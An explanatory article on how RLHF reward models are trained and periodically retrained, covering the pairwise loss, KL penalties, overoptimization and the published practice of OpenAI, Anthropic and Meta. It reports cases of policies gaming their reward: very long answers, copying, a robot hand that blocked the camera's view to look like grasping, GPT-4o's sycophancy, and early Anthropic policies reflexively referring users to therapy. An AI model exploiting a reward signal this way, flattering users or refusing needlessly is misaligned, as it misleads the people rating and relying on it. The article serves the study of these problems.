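# Training and Refreshing the Reward Model During RLHF

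## What a reward model is and where it enters the training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the language model the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

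People can often pick the better of two summaries more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody has a formula for a good summary. But a training run produces far more answers than people could read, so a reward model has to judge them in people's place. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Christiano and colleagues with popularizing RLHF in its present form in 2017. It was first used in simulated robotics and Atari games, and later with language models.

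RLHF is now one part of post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A reward model's score may be only part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on several weighted signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

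### One round of RLHF

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts, most of them paired with such answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), produced the starting policy.

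Next, contractors ranked four to nine answers from OpenAI's models for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these pairs, then used its scores to train the policy on about 31,000 further prompts that needed no human labels.

For this last step OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common policy-gradient algorithm in early RLHF. An answer counts as one episode and each token (a word or piece of a word) as one action. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished answer. Another network, the value function, predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. In small steps, PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than predicted and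 lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. Ouyang and colleagues started the value function from the reward model's weights, so the reward model affected training through both its scores and the value function's starting weights.

The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote the full reward as

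R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The fraction is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) mostly used a β of 0.05. At that value, if training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35 points of reward.

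The logarithm in this formula, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the current policy and its starting point, so the term is called a KL penalty. Estimating it takes little compute, since it only requires sampling answers from the policy and taking the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

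One round consists of collecting comparisons, training the reward model and optimizing the policy. A developer can then start another round by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers. Refreshing the reward model means retraining or updating it on answers from a newer policy. InstructGPT's comparisons included some answers from PPO-trained policies, but most came from supervised ones.

A reward model can also improve answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, for the KL distance between the resulting output distribution and the policy's own. The distance is 1.8 for 16 answers and only 5.9 for 1,000. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected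 answers.

### A language model with a single output

Most reward models are language models with a different last layer. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, and its final "unembedding" layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next. To make a reward model, a developer replaces the unembedding layer with a linear layer that has a single output. The input is the prompt followed by the answer. Lambert's code in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF takes the output at the last token, where the network has processed the whole text.

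Stiennon and colleagues initialized the new layer at random and took all the other weights from a supervised model. If the internal list is 4,096 numbers long, the new layer has about 4,100 parameters, compared with several billion inherited ones. Nearly everything the reward model can detect in an answer therefore depends on the checkpoint it started from, at least until training on the comparisons begins to change the inherited weights.

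A reward model can overfit its comparison data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the model overfit in a single pass, because each answer in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same batch solved the problem. Lambert notes that developers typically train a reward model for one pass over the data.

A generative reward model keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its judgment as text. According to Lambert, these models tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward model benchmarks but are cheaper to set up.

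### From comparisons to a loss

The labels record which answer won and give no scores, so training needs a rule that connects two scores to the chance of a win. The usual choice is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network's output can be any number, including a negative one, so the derivation sets p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is the score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives

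P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Maximizing a probability is the same as minimizing its negative logarithm, and the result is the standard pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

| Gap between the two scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Loss if people chose that answer | Loss if people chose the other |
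|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

In the middle row, answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, so the model's predicted preference for A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the label agrees and 1.31 if it doesn't. The two losses always differ by exactly the gap between the scores, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The best gap depends on how people's preferences split. If 73% of people prefer A and 27% prefer B, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and moving the scores further apart raises it.

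Adding 100 to both scores changes them to 102 and 101, but the gap is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the pairwise loss does not determine the overall level of the scores. An answer that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall level by shifting all scores after training so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Some developers instead add a centring penalty to the loss.

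The usual test of a finished reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.4% accuracy on labellers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% on other labellers. These figures are low partly because the training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. At that rate of agreement, if labellers judge independently, even a perfect forecast of the majority view would score only about 73% to 84%. The lower figure applies if the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs, and the higher if it is spread evenly over all of them.

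### Distribution shift and overoptimization

A reward model's accuracy is measured on answers people have already labelled, which causes problems because policy training changes the answers. Suppose the starting policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and longer answers in that range are better because they leave less out. The reward model learns this pattern and gives one point per hundred words.

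| Typical length of the policy's answers | Reward model's score | Quality as people would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1 | 1.0 |
| 200 words | 2 | 2.0 |
| 300 words | 3 | 2.4 |
| 600 words | 6 | 1.0 |

This reward model has perfect accuracy on held-out pairs from the starting policy. Policy training then lengthens the answers to 300 words, a length with no labeled examples, and later to 600. This change in the answers being scored is called distribution shift. Overoptimization begins somewhere between 300 and 600 words, when true quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. Given a 300-word answer and a 600-word answer, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the longer one 95% of the time, but most people would choose the shorter one.

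Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example, and report that optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert calls length the easiest feature to overoptimize. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new data for the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy gets high scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what people want.

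Scores can mislead even without distribution shift. Gao and colleagues also consider a reward model whose score equals true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for noise that raises the score. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. But true quality still rises, so this noise cannot explain a decline, which they attribute mainly to answers leaving the range of the training data.

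That diagnosis is the reason to refresh the reward model. If people compare some 300-word answers with 600-word ones and choose the shorter, the old reward model has a loss of 3.05 on each such pair, and retraining will quickly change its scores. The KL penalty, by contrast, keeps the policy near the labelled answers. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive how far the policy can safely move when the comparisons are collected in advance. They find that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify only about 2.3 more units of KL distance.

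### Gold and proxy reward models

The invented example listed the true quality in a column. In a real run, filling that column would mean paying people to judge fresh answers at many stages of training, and detecting small differences would take a great many judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost with a simulation in which a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, the gold reward model, stood in for the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models.

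The design lets researchers measure "true" quality at every step of training. They can also repeat a run with the same gold model while changing one thing, such as the proxy's size or the number of comparisons. Researchers still use the design at larger scale. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons.

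A gold reward model is still a poor substitute for people in some respects. In Gao and colleagues' main design, it always labels the higher-scoring answer as better, whereas InstructGPT's labellers disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. Aouad and colleagues partly address this by also running experiments with random label noise, though human errors need not be random. The gold and proxy models are also both neural networks built from language models, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models could prevent the results from applying to real settings. If both models make the same mistake, the simulation will not detect it. Another check, which Lambert credits to Anthropic, relies more directly on human judgments. It splits the human comparisons in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimizes against one and evaluates with the other. The two models can still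 share mistakes because they are trained on the same labellers' comparisons.

The simulation also treats the judge as right by definition, but human judges can be wrong about what is good for them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people judged from flat images. It learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. OpenAI had a similar problem with a commercial model in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Refreshing the reward model on more ratings of the same kind would not obviously have helped. Simulations are therefore better evidence of how a reward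 model drifts from its judge than of whether the judge is right.

### The choices a developer has to make

Before training, the developer chooses the reward model's size and a starting checkpoint, which supplies most of its parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing power and partly because training larger ones could be unstable. The developer also chooses a loss, which may be the plain pairwise loss or a variant that accounts for how strongly people preferred one response over the other. The reward may come from a single model or from the combined scores of several, called an ensemble.

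Other decisions recur as the policy changes. The developer must decide when to refresh the reward model, and whether to train it on only the newest policy's answers or on a mix of old and new. Each time, the developer must also judge whether the reward model is good enough to train against. Accuracy on held-out pairs is the easiest measure to get, but the answers in those pairs usually come from policies that will be out of date as the next stretch of training proceeds.

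## Early reports of retraining during policy optimization, 2019 to 2022

Early evidence that a reward model needs fresh comparisons came from experiments on Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues tried training a reward model only on comparisons gathered at the start of a run, with poor results. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. As its play changed, the agent reached situations that the early comparisons hadn't covered, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

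From 2019 to 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic retrained reward models for language models using paid human labellers. Most of what they published about retraining describes how they did it. They compared fresh labels with an equal number of old ones in only two papers, one from each company.

### Collecting labels during PPO

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a book passage in a positive style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarizing Reddit posts, and summarizing news articles. Labellers picked the best of four answers. In "offline" runs, all the answers came from the original model. In "online" runs, labellers also judged answers from the current policy during PPO.

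The online runs followed a schedule:

l(n) = N0 + (N − N0)(1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²)

l(n) is the number of labels required before PPO episode n, N0 is the number collected before PPO begins, N is the final total and Nπ is the total number of PPO episodes, 2 million. Halfway through, n/Nπ is 1/2 and the last factor is 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, so three quarters of the additional labels are due by then. The table applies the formula to an invented run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000.

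| Progress through PPO | Share of additional labels due | Total labels due |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 19% | 19,500 |
| 25% | 44% | 31,875 |
| 50% | 75% | 47,500 |
| 75% | 94% | 56,875 |
| End | 100% | 60,000 |

PPO paused whenever labeling fell behind schedule. Collecting most of the labels early helps because a label can only affect the training that follows it.

Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before PPO and 19 more times during it. They retrained after equal numbers of new labels, and because they collected labels faster early on, about three quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half of the run. Each time, they discarded the old reward model, put a new random output layer on the original pretrained model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They also rescaled each reward model so that its scores for the original model's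 answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a new reward model could have changed the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty, even if it ranked answers exactly as the old one did.

They had also hoped to let the policy and the reward model share one network, which might have kept the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million episodes, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. To keep up, the reward model would have needed many passes over the same labels and would have overfit.

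Online collection made no difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies tied at 50% on positive continuations, and the online policy won 52% of the time on descriptive ones. These tasks needed little data, as 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. On summarization, with 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the offline policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate.

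Each of these comparisons used about 1,000 passages or articles, with three labellers voting on each, so chance in the judging can't explain a 64% win, though chance in the training might. The policy trained on 60,000 online labels beat the one trained on 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, and it is hard to see why doubling the labels would make a policy worse. If two training runs can differ that much by luck, a single online run beating a single offline run is suggestive but not conclusive.

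A more serious problem was that the labels favoured copying. The online summarization policy had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and copying is quick to check. Labellers and researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% between researchers and 25% by chance. The online policy's win therefore shows that fresh labels helped it please these labellers, and more frequent retraining would have fitted their faulty preference more closely.

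### OpenAI's move to batches

Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the copying on continuous label collection. By the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model, and they often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had finished. Labelling, reward model training and PPO also ran together, so a bug in any of them broke the whole run. They planned to switch to collecting labels in batches, training a reward model on one batch and freezing it while the policy trained, then collecting another batch from the new policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) returns to near-continuous learning, with updates possible after every 64 choices, but a simulator makes the choices, so there are no labellers to supervise.

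In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches of comparisons to labellers, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. The slower pace left time to train labellers and give them feedback. On pairs of summaries from a supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) accepts that low-quality feedback caused the earlier copying.

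That explanation is probably incomplete. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started their policies from supervised fine-tuning, whereas the policies that copied most in 2019 had started from a pretrained model. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a supervised model, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, even though they collected labels the same way.

Stiennon and colleagues had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time". Their label counts show that answers from PPO-trained policies entered the data slowly.

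| Reward model | Comparisons in its training data | Comparisons with at least one summary from a PPO-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 0% |
| Second | 41,914 | 0% |
| Third | 47,145 | 6% |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 23% |

Human evaluations showed clear overoptimization against the third reward model. The researchers trained policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. About 12,000 comparisons involving these policies and others trained against the third reward model were then added to the training data for the fourth. Theory would recommend refreshing the reward model this way, but the benefit is unknown because the fourth reward model had 37% more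 comparisons than the third, and successive reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data. The final policies started again from a supervised model, not from an earlier PPO policy.

Comparisons between summaries from trained policies were also harder to judge. Researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same PPO policy. A batch of fresh comparisons may therefore contain more noise than an old batch of the same size. The labellers' standards could also have shifted between batches, so most batches repeated a comparison between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant.

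Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the InstructGPT paper that developers can continuously repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy. But only a minority of their own comparisons came from PPO-trained policies, and they did not measure what those comparisons added.

### Anthropic's evidence that high scores mislead

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early account of refreshing the reward model. Anthropic trained policies and reward models of up to 52 billion parameters for this work. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

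Before adding data from trained policies, Bai and colleagues examined how reliable high reward-model scores were. A reward model is well calibrated if, when the difference between two replies' scores implies a 73% chance that people will prefer one of them, people choose that reply about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on helpfulness data were well calibrated on ordinary held-out pairs. But when the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold.

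They suggested that accuracy fell because good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores. Similar scores would reduce accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model. For example, a score gap of 0.2 predicts a 55% chance that the higher-scoring reply is preferred, so a calibrated model is wrong on 45% of such pairs. Falling accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that high scores are miscalibrated.

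Bai and colleagues at Anthropic got better evidence from a split-half check. They trained a "train" reward model on one half of the comparisons and a "test" model on the other. They then optimized policies against the train model and scored the results with both models, subtracting from each score that model's average on a common set of answers. The two scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the train model giving the higher score, because the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to that model.

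The divergence shows that the training score had come to overestimate quality, but true quality could still have been rising more slowly than the score. The 150,000-sample mark is not a general deadline for refreshing the reward model, because these runs limited replies to 32 tokens and each reward model was trained on only half the data.

Bai and colleagues attributed the unreliable scores to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring replies. Chaudhari and colleagues similarly attributed them to the reward model's initial training data, which consisted of outputs that earned low rewards.

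### Weekly rounds of fresh data

Anthropic's remedy was "iterated online RLHF". The researchers trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers talk to it. They added the resulting comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, trained new policies against those, and repeated the process. They updated the deployed models roughly once a week for about five weeks. "Online" meant something different here than it had in 2019, because each reward model stayed fixed while a policy trained against it.

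The helpfulness data came from three sources:

| Source of the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling from the starting model, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 |
| RLHF-trained policies, updated about weekly | 22,000 |

Fresh comparisons from RLHF policies made up only about 19% of the final helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues carried only the data over from one round to the next, and retrained the reward model and the policy "from scratch" on each iteration. For the policy, this meant returning to the starting model, a language model fine-tuned to behave as if it had been given examples of a helpful assistant. They had not tried updating a single reward model or policy continuously.

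RLHF could narrow the range of replies a policy gives, which would make the new comparisons less varied. To limit this, Anthropic deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. This also let the researchers compare the policies.

Fresh data mattered more in this set-up because the KL penalty did little to keep the policy near the labelled answers. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.05 in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues. At a KL distance of 100, which is more than Bai and colleagues' policies usually reached, the smaller coefficient gives a penalty of 0.1 points of reward and the larger one gives 5. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

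The new comparisons filled in the upper end of the score range. The final reward model scored replies from best-of-n sampling higher on the whole than replies from the starting model, and replies from the RLHF policies higher still. Its accuracy fell from 74% on held-out pairs from the starting model to 70% on best-of-n pairs and 67% on pairs from RLHF policies. A developer who tests each new reward model only on the latest policy's replies could therefore see accuracy fall from round to round simply because the replies are getting better and harder to tell apart.

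Anthropic's work on harmlessness shows why new data must also be of the right kind. Some early policies told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range covered by the data. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful reply and continuing the conversation from it, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Collecting more comparisons in the same way, even at the top of the range, would not have supplied them. Anthropic partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness data.

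### Did the fresh data make better policies?

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to those trained on the earlier, static data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because the newer policies also drew on about 20% more comparisons, their reward model could process conversations twice as long, and PPO made more passes over each batch of samples.

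Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, for helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots from the two runs and clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixed data. The researchers plotted this result as Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and gave no overall win rate.

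This is the best early evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of worse ones. It is weaker evidence about refreshing itself. Two thirds of the mixed data was new, but half of that came from best-of-n sampling, which requires no policy training. A third run without the RLHF comparisons would have shown whether they added anything. Each policy also trained against one fixed reward model throughout, so the experiment did not test the weekly schedule.

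Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, in which case the newer comparisons may have had better labels as well as better replies. The policies also trained on different prompts, because each used prompts from its own comparison data, supplemented with prompts written by a language model.

Even after the weekly rounds, the reward model overestimated progress. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the final policies found significantly less improvement than its scores had predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from distribution shift in the conversations that preceded the replies. During training, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had conducted, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the models being compared had written all the earlier replies. When the researchers scored the test conversations, the predictions came considerably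 closer to people's choices.

Other work from this period has similar limits. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training for agents that follow people's instructions, such as requests to build a tower. The researchers collected 55,000 episodes with an initial agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, and then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent. They trained the next reward model on both sets, so it had fresher data than the previous one and more than twice as much.

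These projects are useful because they used real labellers at a realistic scale. They could therefore show effects that a gold reward model doesn't reproduce, such as labellers coming to prefer copied sentences, finding good answers harder to compare, or improving over five weeks. But the researchers rarely repeated a run or changed one thing at a time, and none of them compared different refresh schedules with everything else held fixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds with a gold reward model instead.

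## Llama 2's five rounds and the practice reported since

Meta refreshed its reward models on a much larger scale for Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company collected 14 weekly batches of human comparisons and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The batches contained 1,418,091 comparisons in total, about 12 times as many as Anthropic's helpfulness data. Meta mainly wanted to build a good chatbot, so the paper documents the procedure closely but tests few of its parts separately.

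### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta first fine-tuned its models on 27,540 example answers. It stopped there because the fine-tuned model's answers often rivalled those written by annotators, and had the annotators spend their time on comparisons instead. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw two answers and had to choose one, then rated the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta made the answers more varied by taking the two from different variants of the model and by varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

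Annotators compared answers for helpfulness and for safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. In the safety task, they concentrated on adversarial prompts and recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of these comparisons only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out any comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

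The batches grew quickly, because Meta took on more annotators and they became faster with practice.

| Batch | New comparisons | Total so far | Newest batch's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 100% |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 41% |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 30% |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 21% |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 18% |

Because the batches grew, the last seven of the 14 supplied 80% of the comparisons, so a reward model could train on all the data and still learn mostly from recent answers. If the batches had all been the same size, the last one would have made up only 7% of the data. A developer with a fixed number of annotators would have to give new comparisons extra weight, or drop old ones, to get the same balance.

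Meta said it collected new comparisons because of distribution shift. As the policy improved, its answers changed, and Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't trained on the new kind of answer. Before each new round of tuning, they therefore gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models. They cited earlier research for the warning and did not measure how fast any of their own reward models lost accuracy. They did train reward models on growing amounts of the weekly data, and accuracy was still rising at the largest amount. But each successive reward model was trained on more comparisons as well as newer ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

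The prompts changed over the 14 weeks too. Meta asked annotators to start with simple requests and move on to harder ones, and it deliberately collected longer conversations. The average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, so an old reward model would have been used on unfamiliar prompts as well as unfamiliar answers.

### Two reward models and one score

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model would have had to learn both standards at once, and they can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, might be helpful to the person asking but aren't safe. Both models started from chat-model checkpoints and used the pairwise loss with some additions, including a margin for strong preferences. Meta trained each for one pass over its data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

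Meta trained the helpfulness model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, together with equal parts of its safety data and public datasets. It trained the safety model on all of its safety comparisons and Anthropic's public harmlessness data, with helpfulness comparisons making up the remaining 10% of the mix. The helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe and the better one had to be chosen on other grounds.

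The public datasets contained about 1.5 million comparisons, more than a million of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Meta first used these datasets because it had too few comparisons of its own. In principle they should have become unnecessary, since the reward models only had to judge Llama 2's answers. Meta kept them because they did no visible harm and might make the reward models harder for the policy to exploit. Even the latest reward model was therefore trained partly on text that no version of Llama 2 wrote.

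During PPO, Meta combined the two scores, each between 0 and 1, with a simple rule:

- If the prompt carries a tag marking it as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

The chosen score then went through the logit function, log[p/(1 − p)], which maps values between 0 and 1 back to the full range of real numbers. The table applies the rule to three invented answers.

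| Tagged prompt? | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score used | After the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| No | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The second answer is the more helpful of the two untagged ones, but its low safety score cancels that advantage. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. If those rates held during training, nearly half of the unsafe answers to untagged prompts would have received only a helpfulness score.

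Finally, Meta "whitened" the scores, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It did this for stability and to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. Whitening also preserves that proportion when a new reward model replaces an old one, much as Ziegler and colleagues' rescaling did in 2019.

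### Accuracy as the answers improve

Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so its test sets covered answers from the whole project. The next table gives each final reward model's accuracy on its own kind of comparison.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
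| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was trained on more than a million comparisons and reached an overall accuracy of 63%, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 on the same helpfulness pairs. Near-ties explain much of the low accuracy. Annotators had to choose even when they were unsure, so many of the labels on these pairs are close to random, and no reward model could predict them correctly much more than half the time. When one response was clearly better, the helpfulness model was right four times out of five.

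Over the 14 batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to improvements in the policies, which meant that annotators more often had to choose between two good answers and less often saw one that was plainly worse.

Anthropic's reward model had also been less accurate on pairs from better policies, and Meta's figures show how much a change in the mix of pairs can lower accuracy by itself. Suppose an early batch contains 30% "significantly better" pairs, 30% "better", 25% "slightly better" and 15% near-ties. At the accuracies in the table, the helpfulness model would score 67.9% on it. If those shares become 10%, 25%, 30% and 35% in a later batch, the same model would score 62.4%, more than five points lower, even though it is no worse at any kind of comparison. A refresh could even improve the reward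 model at every level of difficulty and still be followed by a lower overall accuracy, if the new pairs are harder.

Accuracy at each strength of preference is a fairer measure, though annotators who see better answers every week may also change what they count as "significantly better". Running the old and new reward models on the same fresh comparisons avoids that problem and directly measures how much the refresh improved accuracy. Touvron and colleagues do not report how accuracy at each strength changed from round to round, but they consider accuracy on the clear pairs the most important for improving the policy.

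### From V1 to V5

Meta collected fourteen weekly batches of comparisons and trained five policies, which is about three weeks of labels per policy. Up to V4, it trained the policies only by rejection sampling, using the best reward model then available to choose among the 70-billion-parameter policy's answers. Each version started from the base model, not from the previous version's weights. Meta trained the smaller models on the largest model's answers, so they benefited from the reward model without direct optimization that could exploit its weaknesses.

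The sampling temperature needed checking in every round, because a temperature tuned for one version of the model could waste computing power on the next. A higher temperature gives more varied answers and so a better chance that one of them is very good. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3, which differed from the best temperature after supervised fine-tuning.

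After V4, Meta added PPO, running it on the model produced by rejection sampling before sampling again. PPO lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, and Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. One reward model therefore scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers per run. OpenAI's 2019 runs replaced the reward model after a similar number, 100,000 episodes on average. Each iteration took about 330 seconds on Meta's largest model, so a PPO run took 18 to 37 hours, compared with weeks for the labelling that preceded it.

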